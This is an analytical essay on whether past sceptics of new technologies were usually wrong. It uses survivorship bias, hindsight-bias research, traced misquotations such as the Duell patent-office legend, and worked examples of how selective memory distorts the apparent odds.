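# Survivorship bias in judging technological optimism: were the sceptics of new technologies usually wrong?

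## What does the argument from mistaken sceptics claim?

People often defend unproven technologies with the argument from mistaken sceptics. They point out that experts once dismissed the aeroplane, the transistor or the solar cell, and conclude that experts who dismiss something today deserve little attention. Here, a sceptic is anyone who said that a technology would not work, come soon or matter. An optimist is someone who forecast that it would work, arrive by some date or come into wide use. The usual objection to the argument is survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group from the members that passed a selection, in this case technologies that succeeded, such as the aeroplane.

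Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Experts doubted that aeroplanes, transistors and solar cells would succeed.
2. All three succeeded, so those experts were wrong.
3. Experts who doubt a new technology are therefore usually wrong.
4. Experts now doubt some new technology.
5. Their doubts therefore deserve little weight.

People who use the argument tend to leave step 3 unstated, though the argument depends almost entirely on it. Steps 1 and 2 are historical claims that anyone can check. But three cases, or thirty, show that sceptics were "usually" wrong only if the cases were chosen without regard to how they turned out.

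A weaker version of the argument avoids this problem. It claims only that people shouldn't treat expert doubt as final. One working aeroplane that experts had called impossible is enough to show this, however the example was chosen. But writers often start with the weaker version and end up claiming the stronger one.

### The argument in use

Zitelmann (2026) makes this argument in a newspaper column, *Prije nego što se nasmijete Elonu Musku, sjetite se braće Rajte* ("Before you laugh at Elon Musk, remember the Wright brothers"). He defends Musk's plans for a permanent settlement on the Moon in the coming decade and, after that, a self-sustaining city of a million people on Mars. He recalls that in October 1903 *The New York Times* guessed that a real flying machine might take one to ten million years, and the Wrights flew that December. In 1920 the same paper mocked the rocket pioneer Robert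 Goddard, and it printed a correction in July 1969, when astronauts were on their way to the Moon. Zitelmann begins by reasonably asking readers to be careful before they call a great vision impossible, but by the end he claims that the greatest technological breakthroughs came much faster than experts, journalists and the public thought possible.

Zitelmann's sentence covers only "the greatest breakthroughs", which by definition succeeded. Even if it is true of all of them, it doesn't show what share of doubted technologies succeed, which is what a reader would want to know when considering a city on Mars. In the 1903 example, the *Times* was writing about a particular machine, Samuel Langley's Aerodrome, which had just fallen into the Potomac. EAA's *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule*, an aviation association's tribute to the Wrights, also records that Langley's team tried again two months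 later and failed again.

The same argument is used to defend quite different technologies. The Good Food Institute, a non-profit that promotes alternatives to conventional meat, has used it for meat grown from animal cells. strategy+business' *A brief history of tech skepticism* offers it as a reason not to dismiss the metaverse, a proposed virtual world that is shared and always on. The magazine lists dismissals of fourteen technologies, from the railway in 1825 to the iPhone in 2006, all of which succeeded. It does not trace the quotations to their sources.

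### Clarke's first law

The most quotable form of the argument comes from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke. "When a distinguished but elderly scientist states that something is possible," he wrote in *Hazards of Prophecy* (1962), "he is almost certainly right." People use the second half: "When he states that something is impossible, he is very probably wrong." Clarke was partly joking, and explained that in physics "elderly" means over thirty. The essay is a chapter of his book *Profiles of the Future*, and SF Encyclopedia's *Clarke's Laws* confirms that the law first appeared there, in 1962, as "Clarke's Law". The wording varies between sources, and the version that EAA took from a 1969 issue of *The New Yorker* has "very likely" in both halves.

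Clarke did call the law a "fact of observation", though, so it is reasonable to ask what he had observed. Arsov (2025), in *Quotes*, copied out long extracts from the book, which show that Clarke was quite open about his method. He wrote that it is instructive to see what success other prophets have had, and "even more instructive to see where they have failed". He then described scientists who were wrong about electric light, flight, rockets and nuclear energy. He sorted their mistakes into failures of nerve, where the critic had the facts but would not accept what they implied, and failures of imagination, where the vital fact was still undiscovered. This is a good way to study how clever people go wrong, but "very probably" is a claim about frequency, and a collection of failures cannot show how often sceptics were wrong.

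Clarke also knew of cases where the sceptics were right. In defending Edison's light bulb, he said it was no wild dream like perpetual motion, which physicists reject and nobody has made work. His own chart of things people have long expected lists flying machines and submarines in the same column as levitation, telepathy and communication with the dead. Writing about pseudoscience in 1977, Isaac Asimov added a corollary, reprinted in SF Encyclopedia, that when the lay public rallies fervently round an idea that the elderly scientists denounce, the scientists are probably right. This large exception means that the sceptics' record depends on which doubted ideas are counted.

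### The missing cases

Farnam Street's *Survivorship Bias* quotes Cicero's classic story about this kind of mistake. Someone challenges Diagoras, who denies that the gods look after people, to consider how many have been saved by their prayers. Diagoras answers that he can see those who were saved, "but where are those painted who were shipwrecked?" Even if every sailor in the pictures prayed and survived, the pictures don't show whether praying helped, because the drowned may have prayed just as hard and nobody painted them.

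For technologies, the full gallery would have four parts.

| | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Doubted | Home television, which a leading editor thought too complex for the living room | Perpetual-motion machines, none of which has ever worked |
| Welcomed | The polio vaccine, which the public greeted with celebration in 1955 | Supersonic airliners: Britain and France paid for Concorde, but only fourteen entered airline service, and the last retired in 2003 |

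The argument from mistaken sceptics uses only the top-left box. Adding more entries to that box, however well documented, does not strengthen the argument. The astronomer Carl Sagan made this point in *Broca's Brain*, quoted by Today in Science History, when he joked that people laughed at Columbus and at the Wright brothers, "but they also laughed at Bozo the clown".

Real technologies do not fit so neatly into one row. Concorde had fierce critics and the aeroplane had devoted backers. Individual forecasts are a better unit to count than whole technologies, because each forecast is either optimistic or sceptical.

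### Three questions that get run together

To find out whether sceptics are usually wrong, one needs the whole top row, meaning the doubted technologies that failed as well as those that succeeded. Finding out whether optimists are usually right takes the bottom row. Clarke's law answers both questions together, but they are separate, because an optimist and a sceptic can both be wrong or both be right. If an optimist promises a machine by 1970, a sceptic says it will never exist, and it arrives in 1990, both were wrong. If an optimist says an airliner will fly, a sceptic says it will lose money, and it flies but loses money, both were right.

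Step 5 of the argument depends on whether doubted technologies fail more often than welcomed ones, which is a different question from whether sceptics are usually wrong. Suppose that 60 of every 100 doubted technologies succeed, compared with 95 of every 100 welcomed ones. The sceptics are then wrong more often than not, but their doubt is still a serious warning, because doubted technologies fail 40% of the time and welcomed ones only 5%. Now suppose that only 10 of every 100 succeed in either group. The sceptics are then right nine times out of ten, but their doubt is no guide to which technologies will fail, because welcomed ones fail just as often. Proving step 3 would therefore not be enough to establish step 5.

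A more careful version of the argument uses the old mistakes to make this point about information. Yudkowsky (2017) argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that key developments very often still seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to the people who will build them. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

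Successes are the right cases for testing this claim, since it concerns how breakthroughs looked shortly before they happened. The claim would matter if it were true. Suppose nine in ten breakthroughs looked distant five years ahead. Even if every technology that really was distant also looked distant, the appearance of distance would raise the odds against an early arrival only slightly, by a factor of at most 10/9. The Wright and Fermi examples can't establish the nine-in-ten figure. That would require counting the breakthroughs that people did see coming (the bottom-left box), which make duller anecdotes.

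### Four kinds of doubt

The lists of mistaken sceptics also mix together people who were saying quite different things.

Some sceptics made an impossibility claim, saying that a technology cannot work. One working machine refutes such a claim, but no number of failures can conclusively confirm it. Simon Newcomb's essay against flying machines is usually listed as an example, but a 1926 paper by Professor A. W. Bickerton is a clearer one. Bickerton calculated that a gram of matter needs 15,180 calories to escape the Earth, while a gram of nitroglycerine, the most violent explosive he knew, yields less than 1,500. He concluded that shooting at the Moon was "basically impossible", but a Soviet probe struck it in 1959. His sums were right, but as Clarke replied, the fuel does not have to escape along with the payload. On Bickerton's own figures, a rocket just needs at least ten times as much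 fuel as cargo, and a good deal more once the weight of tanks and motors is included.

Others said that a new technology would not come soon. In December 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had run the American scientific war effort, told a Senate committee that an accurate 3,000-mile rocket carrying an atomic bomb was "impossible for many years". Clarke counts this among the failures of nerve. The Soviet Union first flew a missile of that range in August 1957, almost twelve years later. Bush gave no number, so nobody can settle whether twelve years is "many". Clarke also says in the book's introduction that his only concern is "with what, not with when", which makes Bush a slightly odd example to include.

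Other sceptics doubted that a technology would be commercially viable. Clarke (1977), in *Communications in the Second Century of the Telephone*, recalls that John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding Stories*, refused in the early 1940s to believe that anyone could make a television set cheap and reliable enough for the home. Campbell could hardly have doubted that television worked, since the BBC had begun regular broadcasts in 1936.

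Finally, some sceptics accept that a technology works and sells, but say it will not matter. According to strategy+business, the economist Paul Krugman forecast in 1998 that by 2005 or so it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had.

A working prototype answers doubts about whether a technology can work, but not other kinds of doubt. Concorde, for example, flew very well but did not pay. Much of the argument's persuasive force comes from answering one kind of doubt with an example that refutes another. The Wright brothers' flight does not contradict the view that nobody will finance a city on Mars, or that one will not be built within a century.

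### Hit rates, base rates and reference classes

Replacing the anecdotes with a count requires a hit rate, which is the share of a defined set of forecasts that came true as stated, including their dates. For example, in his first novel, written in 1947, Clarke put the first impact on the Moon in 1959, crewed satellites in 1970 and the Moon landing in 1978. These happened in 1959, 1961 and 1969. His hit rate is one in three if he meant those exact years, but three in three if he meant "by" those years. Whoever does the counting has to choose between these readings first, preferably before looking at the results.

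A base rate is how often something happens in a whole class of cases, called the reference class, before anything is known about the single case. In roulette the base rate is undisputed, because the wheel has 38 pockets and a bet on one number wins 2.63% of the time, as Farnam Street notes. For start-ups, the base rate depends on the reference class. In Scientific American's *How the Survivor Bias Distorts Reality* (2014), the investor David Cowan gave figures for a typical year: investors funded 1,334 start-ups, while 81 reached the stock market and 95 sold for a sum large enough to require public disclosure. Those successes equal 13% of the number funded. But Cowan also estimated that perhaps one start-up in 13 finds such an investor. The base rate of success is therefore roughly 13% for funded companies and about 1% for all companies that seek funding.

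Disputes over new technologies are often disputes about the reference class. In 1936 P. E. Cleator, the founder of the British Interplanetary Society, published a book on space travel in which he reminded readers that people had once thought heavier-than-air flight impossible. He was putting rockets in the same class as aeroplanes. Woolley (1936) replied in *Interplanetary Travel*, a review for *Nature*, that such an analogy "may be misleading", and he thought this one was. His reasons were unrelated to aeroplanes. He argued that, with the fuels then known, a twenty-ton craft would need a rocket of twenty million tons to reach Venus and return, and the travellers would have to erect a two-million-ton rocket on Venus to get home.

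Richard Woolley, who later became Astronomer Royal, told the press in 1956 that space travel was "utter bilge". The following May, in *Going Up* (1957), a Spectator review of a book on space travel, a veteran of Cleator's society cited Newcomb's mistake against him. Sputnik went into orbit that October, and Woolley has regularly appeared on the lists ever since. He was plainly wrong about space travel in general. However, his 1936 calculations concerned people travelling to other planets and back "under present conditions", and ninety years later nobody has made that trip. His 1936 review also proposed sending a rocket a hundred miles up to record the Sun's ultraviolet light, and Clarke acknowledged in a footnote that this was a good idea.

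The *Spectator*'s reviewer was right about space flight, but had a much better reason to believe in it than Newcomb's error. By 1957 the United States had announced a satellite programme, and the reviewer could describe space flight as "practically a *fait accompli*". That was evidence about rockets. A believer in levitation could have cited Newcomb's error just as well, since it was evidence only about Newcomb.

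## Why are the mistaken sceptics the ones we remember?

Newcomb and Woolley are famous as sceptics because they turned out to be wrong. Many people doubted other machines, but almost nobody repeats what they said. Several filters determine which doubts reach modern readers. Most favour sceptics who were wrong, though some favour those who were right.

### Failures leave few reminders

When a doubted technology succeeds, there is a date on which the sceptics were proved wrong. Every 17 December, the anniversary of the Wrights' first flight, journalists have a reason to retell what *The New York Times* wrote in October 1903. A failed technology usually just runs out of money, and nobody marks the day. Sceptics who said "never" are even worse off, because no date can prove them right.

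People have proposed sending passengers through near-vacuum tubes for more than two centuries, and Musk's Hyperloop is a recent version of the idea. *Exercising caution in the face of techno-optimism*, Rao's review of the environmental scientist Vaclav Smil's book *Invention and Innovation* (2023), reports that some people in the nineteenth century wanted to cover the 600 km from London to Edinburgh in minutes. It adds that not everyone embraced these early schemes. Those doubters have been right for a very long time, but hardly anyone could name one.

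The statistician Andrew Gelman and his correspondent Mark Palko tried to list goals that proved much harder than people expected around 1970, such as fusion power and victory over cancer. Gelman writes in *We're putting together a list of big, high profile goals* that "there were always skeptics" about these goals, but he doesn't name any.

Agar, Whatley and Weijers (2024), in *How to Think about Progress*, blame selective memory. People remember the eradication of smallpox and the Moon landing, and schoolchildren learn about the engines that worked. Few remember that cancer researchers in the early 1970s expected new chemotherapies to defeat the disease within five years. Someone who has never heard of that prediction has no reason to ask who doubted it. The explanation is plausible, but Agar and colleagues argue from examples and do not measure how much faster people forget failures than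 successes.

### Collections of bad predictions

Some writers go looking for old mistakes. The best-known result is *The Experts Speak* (1984), by Christopher Cerf and Victor Navasky, the editor of *The Nation*. Nader reported in a newspaper column, *Navasky's Satire*, that Navasky asked the public to send him "examples of failed expertise" while he was preparing the book. Navasky supplied four samples, all of them doubts. Three concerned technology: Woolley on space travel, an Oxford professor on electric light, and Franklin Roosevelt on whether aircraft could sink a fleet.

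An appeal like this cannot bring in a sceptic who was right. The publisher says Navasky's revised edition contains "a couple of thousand" examples of expert error. That is a lot of evidence that experts make mistakes, but such a book includes only errors by design, so every expert quoted in it would be wrong even if experts in general were right 99% of the time.

*The Experts Speak*, by Navasky and Cerf, quotes mistaken optimists as well as mistaken sceptics. One is the economist Irving Fisher, who said in October 1929 that share prices had reached "what looks like a permanently high plateau". Someone could therefore use the same book to argue that optimists are usually wrong, and that argument would be no better than the one against sceptics.

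### Sharpened and invented quotations

People usually attribute the most famous sceptical remark about technology, "Everything that can be invented has been invented", to Charles Duell, who ran the US Patent Office in 1899, but his recorded statements were optimistic. Sass (1989), in *A Patently False Patent Myth*, checked Duell's report for that year. In it, Duell recorded growth from 435 patents in 1837 to 25,527 in 1899, and asked Congress to help inventors by improving the patent system. In 1902, he predicted that the new century would make all earlier inventions look "totally insignificant", in a passage reproduced in Popik's *Everything that can be invented has been invented*.

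Popik and Sass between them show how the story grew:

| Year | Version in print |
|---|---|
| 1843 | Henry Ellsworth, the patent commissioner, tells Congress that the pace of invention "seems to presage" an end to human improvement. He then names fields in which he expects more patents. |
| 1899 | In a *Punch* joke, an office boy at a publisher's tells a visiting genius that nobody needs to examine patents, because "everything that can be invented has been invented". |
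| 1920 | A children's sermon describes a letter of 1833 from a young man who is leaving the Patent Office because there will soon be no work. |
| 1957 | A Californian newspaper promotes the young man to director of the office and moves his resignation to 1836. |
| 1976 | A column headed "The experts can often be incorrect" has an unnamed director urging President McKinley to close the office in 1899. |
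| 1981 | Chris Morgan and David Langford repeat the McKinley version in a book of misguided predictions. |
| 1984 | *The Experts Speak* names Duell, and gives the 1981 book as its source. |
| 1985 | The TRW Corporation uses the quotation in full-page magazine advertisements. |

Ellsworth's remark was a rhetorical flourish about how fast patents were multiplying, and Sass thinks the legend may have begun with it. Morgan and Langford (2017) admit in the ebook edition of *Facts & Fallacies* that they printed "a persistent hoax or urban myth", and say that they have since cut a few such quotations or put them in context. O'Toole (2023) reexamined the case in *Anecdote Origin* and reported that researchers had found no significant evidence for the legend.

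The other favourite is the remark "I think there is a world market for maybe five computers", supposedly made in 1943 by Thomas Watson, the head of IBM. IBM's archivists believe it grew out of something his son told shareholders in April 1953. The company had shown the plans for one model, the 701, to about 20 possible customers, expecting five orders, and received 18. The machine rented for at least $12,000 a month, so five was a reasonable guess, and the younger Watson was boasting about how well it had sold. Shapiro, in *Our Daily Bleg*, could trace the familiar wording no further back than Morgan and Langford's 1981 book, although *Der Spiegel* had credited Watson with a similar estimate in 1965. USENIX's *Who said that?*, a slide from a computing conference, presents both the Duell and the Watson lines as genuine.

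In this case, though, real sceptics had made claims similar to the invented quotation. Sir Charles Darwin, the naturalist's grandson and head of Britain's National Physical Laboratory, wrote in 1946 that one machine might well be enough for the whole country. The mathematician Douglas Hartree thought around 1951 that three would be enough. Landau (2008), in *Three digital computers*, found that story in a 1969 lecture by Lord Bowden, who had heard it from Hartree and said that Hartree told it against himself for the rest of his life. History of Computer Communications' *The Entrance of IBM* cites a 1963 *Business Week* report that most people in 1950 had expected eight or ten machines to satisfy everyone.

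Retellings can also leave out the limits of a genuine doubt. The computer pioneer Howard Aiken did say that one or two computers would suffice, but Cohen (1998), in *Howard Aiken on the number of computers needed for the nation*, found that he meant for one special kind of use. Without that context, a fairly reasonable remark sounds ridiculous. Retellings of Woolley's doubts likewise keep "utter bilge" but omit his calculations about trips to other planets. The source of Lord Kelvin's famous verdict on flying machines is also doubtful.

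The two traced quotations show that collectors copied from one another without checking, and that a good story about a foolish expert could spread for decades even when no real expert was behind it. Two cases are too few to show what share of the couple of thousand quotations are false.

### Hindsight

Even an accurately quoted doubt looks worse to a reader who knows what happened next. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to think it was more predictable than it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments on it.

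In the main experiment, Fischhoff randomly assigned students to five groups. They all read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the British campaign of 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only this description. For the other four, it ended with a sentence giving the "true" outcome. Each of these groups read about a different one of four possible outcomes, so three of the four sentences were false. The students then estimated the probability of each outcome.

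Students who were not told the outcome put the chance of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57.2%. Each of these groups had only 20 students, but Fischhoff ran the test six times with four different events. In all 24 comparisons, people who had read that an outcome happened rated it as more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. False outcomes had this effect as well as true ones.

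The students also weighed the evidence differently depending on who they believed had won. One detail in the Gurkha passage was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In one set of groups, students who believed the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, against 4.11 for those who believed the Gurkhas had won. Something similar probably happens to the evidence that old sceptics relied on. Once an aeroplane has flown, the many crashes before it look like useful lessons, though at the time they were a decent reason for doubt.

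In the other two experiments, people who knew an outcome overestimated how much they would have known without it, and how much other people had known without it. Modern readers are likely to make this second mistake about a sceptic of 1900.

The effect is moderate. On average, telling students that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds they gave it. Suppose a sensible observer in 1900 would have given the aeroplane a 25% chance of flying within ten years, which is odds of one to three. Doubling the odds gives two to three, or 40%. An effect of that size would make someone who said "probably not" look less sensible, but not foolish. But the increase was larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely, so sceptics of the most surprising inventions probably suffer most from hindsight.

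Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success, from 2021, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. The 2021 study repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a substantial average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. None of these studies asked about inventions.

Hindsight makes sceptics look foolish when a technology succeeds and its backers look foolish when it fails. Sceptics look foolish more often mainly because people mostly retell stories about successes.

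### What historians proposed

Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker argued in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984) that historians should explain success and failure by the same kinds of cause. By this rule, "it succeeded because it worked" is not an explanation, since people's agreement that it worked also needs explaining. One of their examples is the air-filled bicycle tyre. Its makers offered it as a cure for vibration, which sporting cyclists did not regard as a problem, and many people found it ugly. Opinion changed when cyclists started winning races on it. When sporting cyclists had laughed at it earlier, nobody had yet shown them that it was fast, which was the merit they cared about.

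Graeme Gooday argued in 1998 that a machine fails only in the judgement of particular people who had particular expectations of it. David Edgerton's *The Shock of the Old* (2006) criticises histories that follow a few famous innovations from their first appearance. Edgerton wanted historians of invention to study everything people were inventing at a given time, whatever became of it later. In forecasting terms, he was asking for a sampling frame, a list fixed without regard to outcomes.

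The symmetry rule makes histories of individual sceptics fairer, but it cannot show how often sceptics were right, because even a perfectly symmetrical history of the air tyre covers only one technology that succeeded.

As Rao explains, Smil divides failed inventions into those that turned out to be harmful, those that never lived up to their promise and those that people are still waiting for. Leaded petrol was one of the harmful ones. It stopped engines from "knocking", and General Motors promoted it while dismissing concerns about health. By Smil's account, the United States began to phase it out in the 1970s mainly because of smog, not the danger of lead. The people who had warned about poisoning were right, but even the phase-out did little to make that widely known.

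One of Smil's examples of an unfulfilled promise is the airship, which carried mail, bombs and paying passengers before the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937, killing 35 of the 97 people on board. In a 2006 essay for Natural History, Neil deGrasse Tyson quotes a forecast from December 1900 that the car might have its decade, but that the air ship was "the conveyance of the century". The forecaster, W. W. Townsend, was thinking of blimps and zeppelins, and he was the principal examiner at the US Patent Office. A Patent Office official therefore did misjudge the future at about the time the Duell legend is set, but he was too enthusiastic about a new technology, and the legend is about Duell instead.

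Smil chose his cases by hand, just as Cerf and Navasky did, so his book cannot supply a hit rate either.

### Failed promises and silent pessimists

Some failed promises are well remembered. In a column on Navasky's project, Nader recalls the 1950s claim that atomic energy would be "too cheap to meter". Tyson divides bad forecasts into "doubt and delirium" and gives several examples of delirium about space. In January 1967 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that most experts expected people to land on Mars by 1985. In 1980 the rocket engineer Robert Truax predicted that 50,000 people would be living and working in space by 2000, but in 2000 there were three. Tyson also includes a RAND Corporation forecast that gave a 60% chance of a crewed Moon base by 1986. This is a weaker example, because events given a 60% chance should fail to happen 40% of the time.

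Retelling can exaggerate past optimism as well as past doubt. People still complain that nobody delivered the flying car, but Gelman's impression is that it was "always a bit of a joke", because the problems of energy use and air traffic were obvious from the start. If he is right, many of the people now mocked for believing in flying cars did not fully believe in them.

The futurist Anders Sandberg has suggested another filter, which affects systematic collections of forecasts more than anecdotes. He suspected a "publication bias" in a set of predictions about cultured meat, most of which had proved too optimistic. Pessimists may ignore requests for a forecast because they consider a technology impossible or irrelevant, or they may decline to name a year because they find the timescale too uncertain.

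This could distort a count badly. Suppose that 30 out of 100 experts expect a product within ten years and say so publicly. The other 70 expect it later or never, but only ten of them give a date. Anyone who collects the dated forecasts will find 40, of which 30 are for a product within ten years. If it does not arrive by then, 75% of the collected forecasts will have failed, and the collector would conclude that experts in the field are far too optimistic, even though 70% of them rightly doubted the ten-year date.

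Nobody knows how common such silence is. Sandberg only suspected it, and testing the suspicion would mean asking the people who had not answered. Of all these filters, only hindsight bias has been tested in experiments, and their cases were wars, a riot and psychotherapy patients. The collectors behind books like *The Experts Speak* openly stated how they selected their material, so we don't need an experiment to show that selection.

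Measuring the rest would require a complete set of old forecasts, to see which ones later writers repeat. A reasonable place to begin is Tyson's source for Townsend, the sixteen pages of predictions for the year 2000 that the *Brooklyn Daily Eagle* printed on 30 December 1900. The predictions came from business leaders, pastors, politicians and military men. Tyson quotes a railway manager, George Daniels, who thought that transport could scarcely improve as much in the twentieth century as it had in the nineteenth. Tyson mentions only in passing that Daniels also foresaw affordable world tourism. A researcher could score every forecast in those pages for accuracy, count how often later writers quote each one, and estimate how many times more likely a refuted sceptic is to be remembered than a vindicated one.

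## How far can a remembered sample distort the odds?

Nobody has measured how much more often people remember sceptics who were wrong than sceptics who were right, but simple arithmetic can show how much a given difference would distort the odds.

Imagine 1,000 technologies, each with one sceptic who said it would fail. Of these, 100 succeed, so 900 of the sceptics were right. Suppose a sceptic who was wrong has a 20% chance of appearing in later books and speeches, while one who was right has a 0.1% chance.

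| | Sceptics | Chance of reaching later readers | Expected number who do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, because the technology succeeded | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Right, because it failed | 900 | 0.1% | 0.9 |

Later readers will know of about 21 sceptics, and 20 of them, or 96%, were wrong. Even if every quotation they read is accurate, these readers could easily conclude that sceptics are almost always wrong, although 90% of the full group were right.

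The recall ratio, r, is how many times likelier people are to remember a refuted sceptic than a vindicated one. Here it is 20% divided by 0.1%, or 200. The general rule is:

odds of being wrong among remembered sceptics = odds of being wrong among all sceptics × r

In the example, 100 sceptics were wrong and 900 were right, so the true odds of being wrong are 1 to 9. Multiplying by 200 gives odds of about 22 to 1, equivalent to the same 96%.

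The figure of 200 is invented, but much smaller ratios also distort the odds badly. In the table, the true share of mistaken sceptics stays at 10%.

| r | Share of remembered sceptics who were wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 18% |
| 5 | 36% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 20 | 69% |
| 50 | 85% |
| 200 | 96% |

Even if no single filter is very strong, r can be large, because the ratios of successive filters multiply. Suppose newspapers are five times more likely to revisit a doubt that proved wrong than one that proved right, collectors are four times more likely to copy it from the newspapers, and readers are three times more likely to repeat it. Then r is 5 × 4 × 3, or 60. For a book that includes only errors, such as *The Experts Speak*, r is infinite.

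Dividing the remembered odds by r gives the true odds. Suppose that 19 of every 20 sceptics a person has heard of were wrong. If r is 1, then 95% of all sceptics were wrong. If r is 19, half were, and if r is 200, about 9% were. The same anecdotes fit all three cases, and collecting more of them through the same filters won't show which is correct.

Pointing out survivorship bias in the argument from mistaken sceptics does not show that sceptics were usually right. If r were only 2, a remembered sample in which 95% of sceptics were wrong would still imply that about 90% of all sceptics were wrong.

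The same filter can make optimists look more accurate than they were. Suppose each of the 1,000 technologies also had one optimist, and people remember 20% of the optimists who were right and 0.1% of those who were wrong. Then 96% of the remembered optimists were right, compared with 10% of all the optimists.

### What a doubt is worth

The hypothetical sceptics needed no knowledge of the technologies to be right 90% of the time, because anyone who dismisses every new technology will be right as often as new technologies fail.

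Expert doubt is evidence that a technology will fail only if experts doubt failures more often than successes. Take another 1,000 proposed technologies, this time including some that experts did not doubt. Suppose that 100 again succeed, and that experts doubted 90% of the failures and 50% of the successes.

| | Succeeded | Failed | Total | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubted | 50 | 810 | 860 | 5.8% |
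| Not doubted | 50 | 90 | 140 | 35.7% |
| All | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

Before hearing from the experts, a sensible person would give each of these technologies a 10% chance of succeeding. Learning that experts doubt it should lower that to about 6%, and learning that they don't should raise it to about 36%. Their doubt makes little difference because they doubt most new technologies and this one was probably going to fail anyway, whereas their lack of doubt is rarer and much more informative.

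Counting correct answers would hide this. The experts were right about 860 technologies (the 810 failures they doubted and the 50 successes they did not). Someone who doubted every technology would have been right about more of them, 900, but would be no help to anyone choosing between two.

A list of famous successes could show at most that experts doubted half of them. In this example, the experts' judgment could still be quite useful despite that poor-looking record, because they doubted a much larger share of the failures.

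Judging forecasts only by the technologies that succeeded is misleading even when experts give probabilities. Suppose they give each of 1,000 technologies a 10% chance, and 100 succeed. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because events given a 10% chance happened 10% of the time. Yet someone who looks only at the 100 successes will see that experts thought every one of them unlikely. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) makes the general point with the example of a shop that has sold out of strawberries by midday. If the shop checks its demand forecasts only on such days, they will seem too low, even if they are well calibrated over the whole year. Some of the surprise at breakthroughs would therefore occur even with ideal forecasters.

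### Risks that look good among survivors

The same selection can make ignoring the experts look like a good habit. Jerker Denrell explained the mechanism in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). Managers learn by observing other companies, but they mostly see the survivors, and business books concentrate on the most successful of those. Denrell showed that a risky practice can then seem to improve performance even if it makes no difference on average.

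Suppose 1,000 cautious firms each earn a profit of $5 million. Another 1,000 firms take a gamble, after which half earn $15 million and half lose $5 million. The average is $5 million in both groups. But the firms that lost money close, so an observer who visits the remaining ones finds that the gamblers earn three times as much as the cautious firms, and could wrongly conclude that gambling raises average profit.

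Denrell concluded that this bias favours uninformed and unreliable practices over informed and reliable ones. It also favours putting all of a company's resources into one project over spreading them around. A founder who ignores expert warnings and stakes everything on one machine is likely to do either very well or very badly, and those who do badly are seldom asked about their methods. Interviews with successful founders could therefore suggest that ignoring experts works, even if it doesn't help.

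Adding some failures to the sample may not be enough, because hindsight also affects how people describe a decision. Denrell told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004) that people tend to call a decision "visionary" if it turns out well and "reckless" if it turns out badly. He also conceded that understanding the bias does not by itself reveal what causes success. A company's results depend partly on luck and usually involve too many variables to separate.

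Knowing about the selection doesn't protect people from it either. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) showed participants successful companies whose founders were either all university dropouts or all graduates, then asked them to bet on a new company, with payments designed to reward honest judgement. Participants acknowledged that the examples were biased, but their bets were still strongly swayed by them. This kind of manipulation "would easily pass a fact check", according to *Do success stories cause false beliefs about success*, a University of Pennsylvania news article on the experiment. An accurate list of mistaken sceptics would also pass, although the experiment did not test one.

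### When a correct long shot is a bad sign

People who remember the mistaken sceptics often admire the few optimists who foresaw a breakthrough. Denrell and Christina Fang, of New York University, argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that correctly predicting one can be a sign of poor judgement. They derived this from a formal model, then compared it with two laboratory experiments and a set of professional economic forecasts.

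NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that because extreme outcomes are rare, forecasters who weigh all the available information will seldom predict one. Forecasters who overreact to a promising sign will predict many, so they will make most of the correct predictions of extreme outcomes.

In a simplified version, again with invented numbers, ten of 1,000 new products become big hits. Eight of the ten hits have enthusiastic early customers, but so do 99 of the other 990 products. A product with enthusiastic early customers therefore has only an 8 in 107 chance of becoming a hit, or about 7.5%.

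- A careful forecaster who has to answer yes or no will say no every time, and will be right about 990 products.
- An excitable forecaster says yes whenever the early customers are enthusiastic. This forecaster correctly calls eight hits, misses two and raises 99 false alarms, so is right about 899 products.

Anyone looking for a person who predicted a big hit will find the excitable forecaster, who made ten times as many mistakes. With many forecasters, there will almost inevitably be someone like this to find. In a *Boston Globe* article quoted in *Inside the Paradox of Predictions* (2011), Joe Keohane wrote that somebody will have foreseen almost any surprise, "even if that person has seldom been right about anything else".

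The careful forecaster in this example has the same advantage as a blanket sceptic, who can score 99% by saying no to everything without identifying a single hit. The excitable forecaster's list of 107 products contains eight of the ten hits, which could be valuable to an investor if a hit pays enough to cover many failures. The excitable forecaster's mistake is to be confident about each product on the list. If both had to give probabilities, the careful forecaster could give each of those products a 7.5% chance and would clearly do better.

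The result also depends on how noisy the evidence is. If only one of the 990 other products had enthusiastic early customers, eight of the nine products with such customers would be hits, and the careful forecaster would also predict their success. A correct bold forecast suggests poor judgement only when the available evidence could not have justified it. The *Spectator* reviewer who expected space flight in May 1957 already knew of an official satellite programme, so that forecast does not suggest poor judgement.

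### The experiments and the Wall Street Journal forecasts

In the laboratory experiments, people who made wild bets that succeeded were on average the worst predictors, according to the summary of an interview with Denrell (2013), *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*. Denrell said that personality seemed to lead people to make wild predictions in the laboratory. He added that professional forecasters also have other incentives, such as television ratings.

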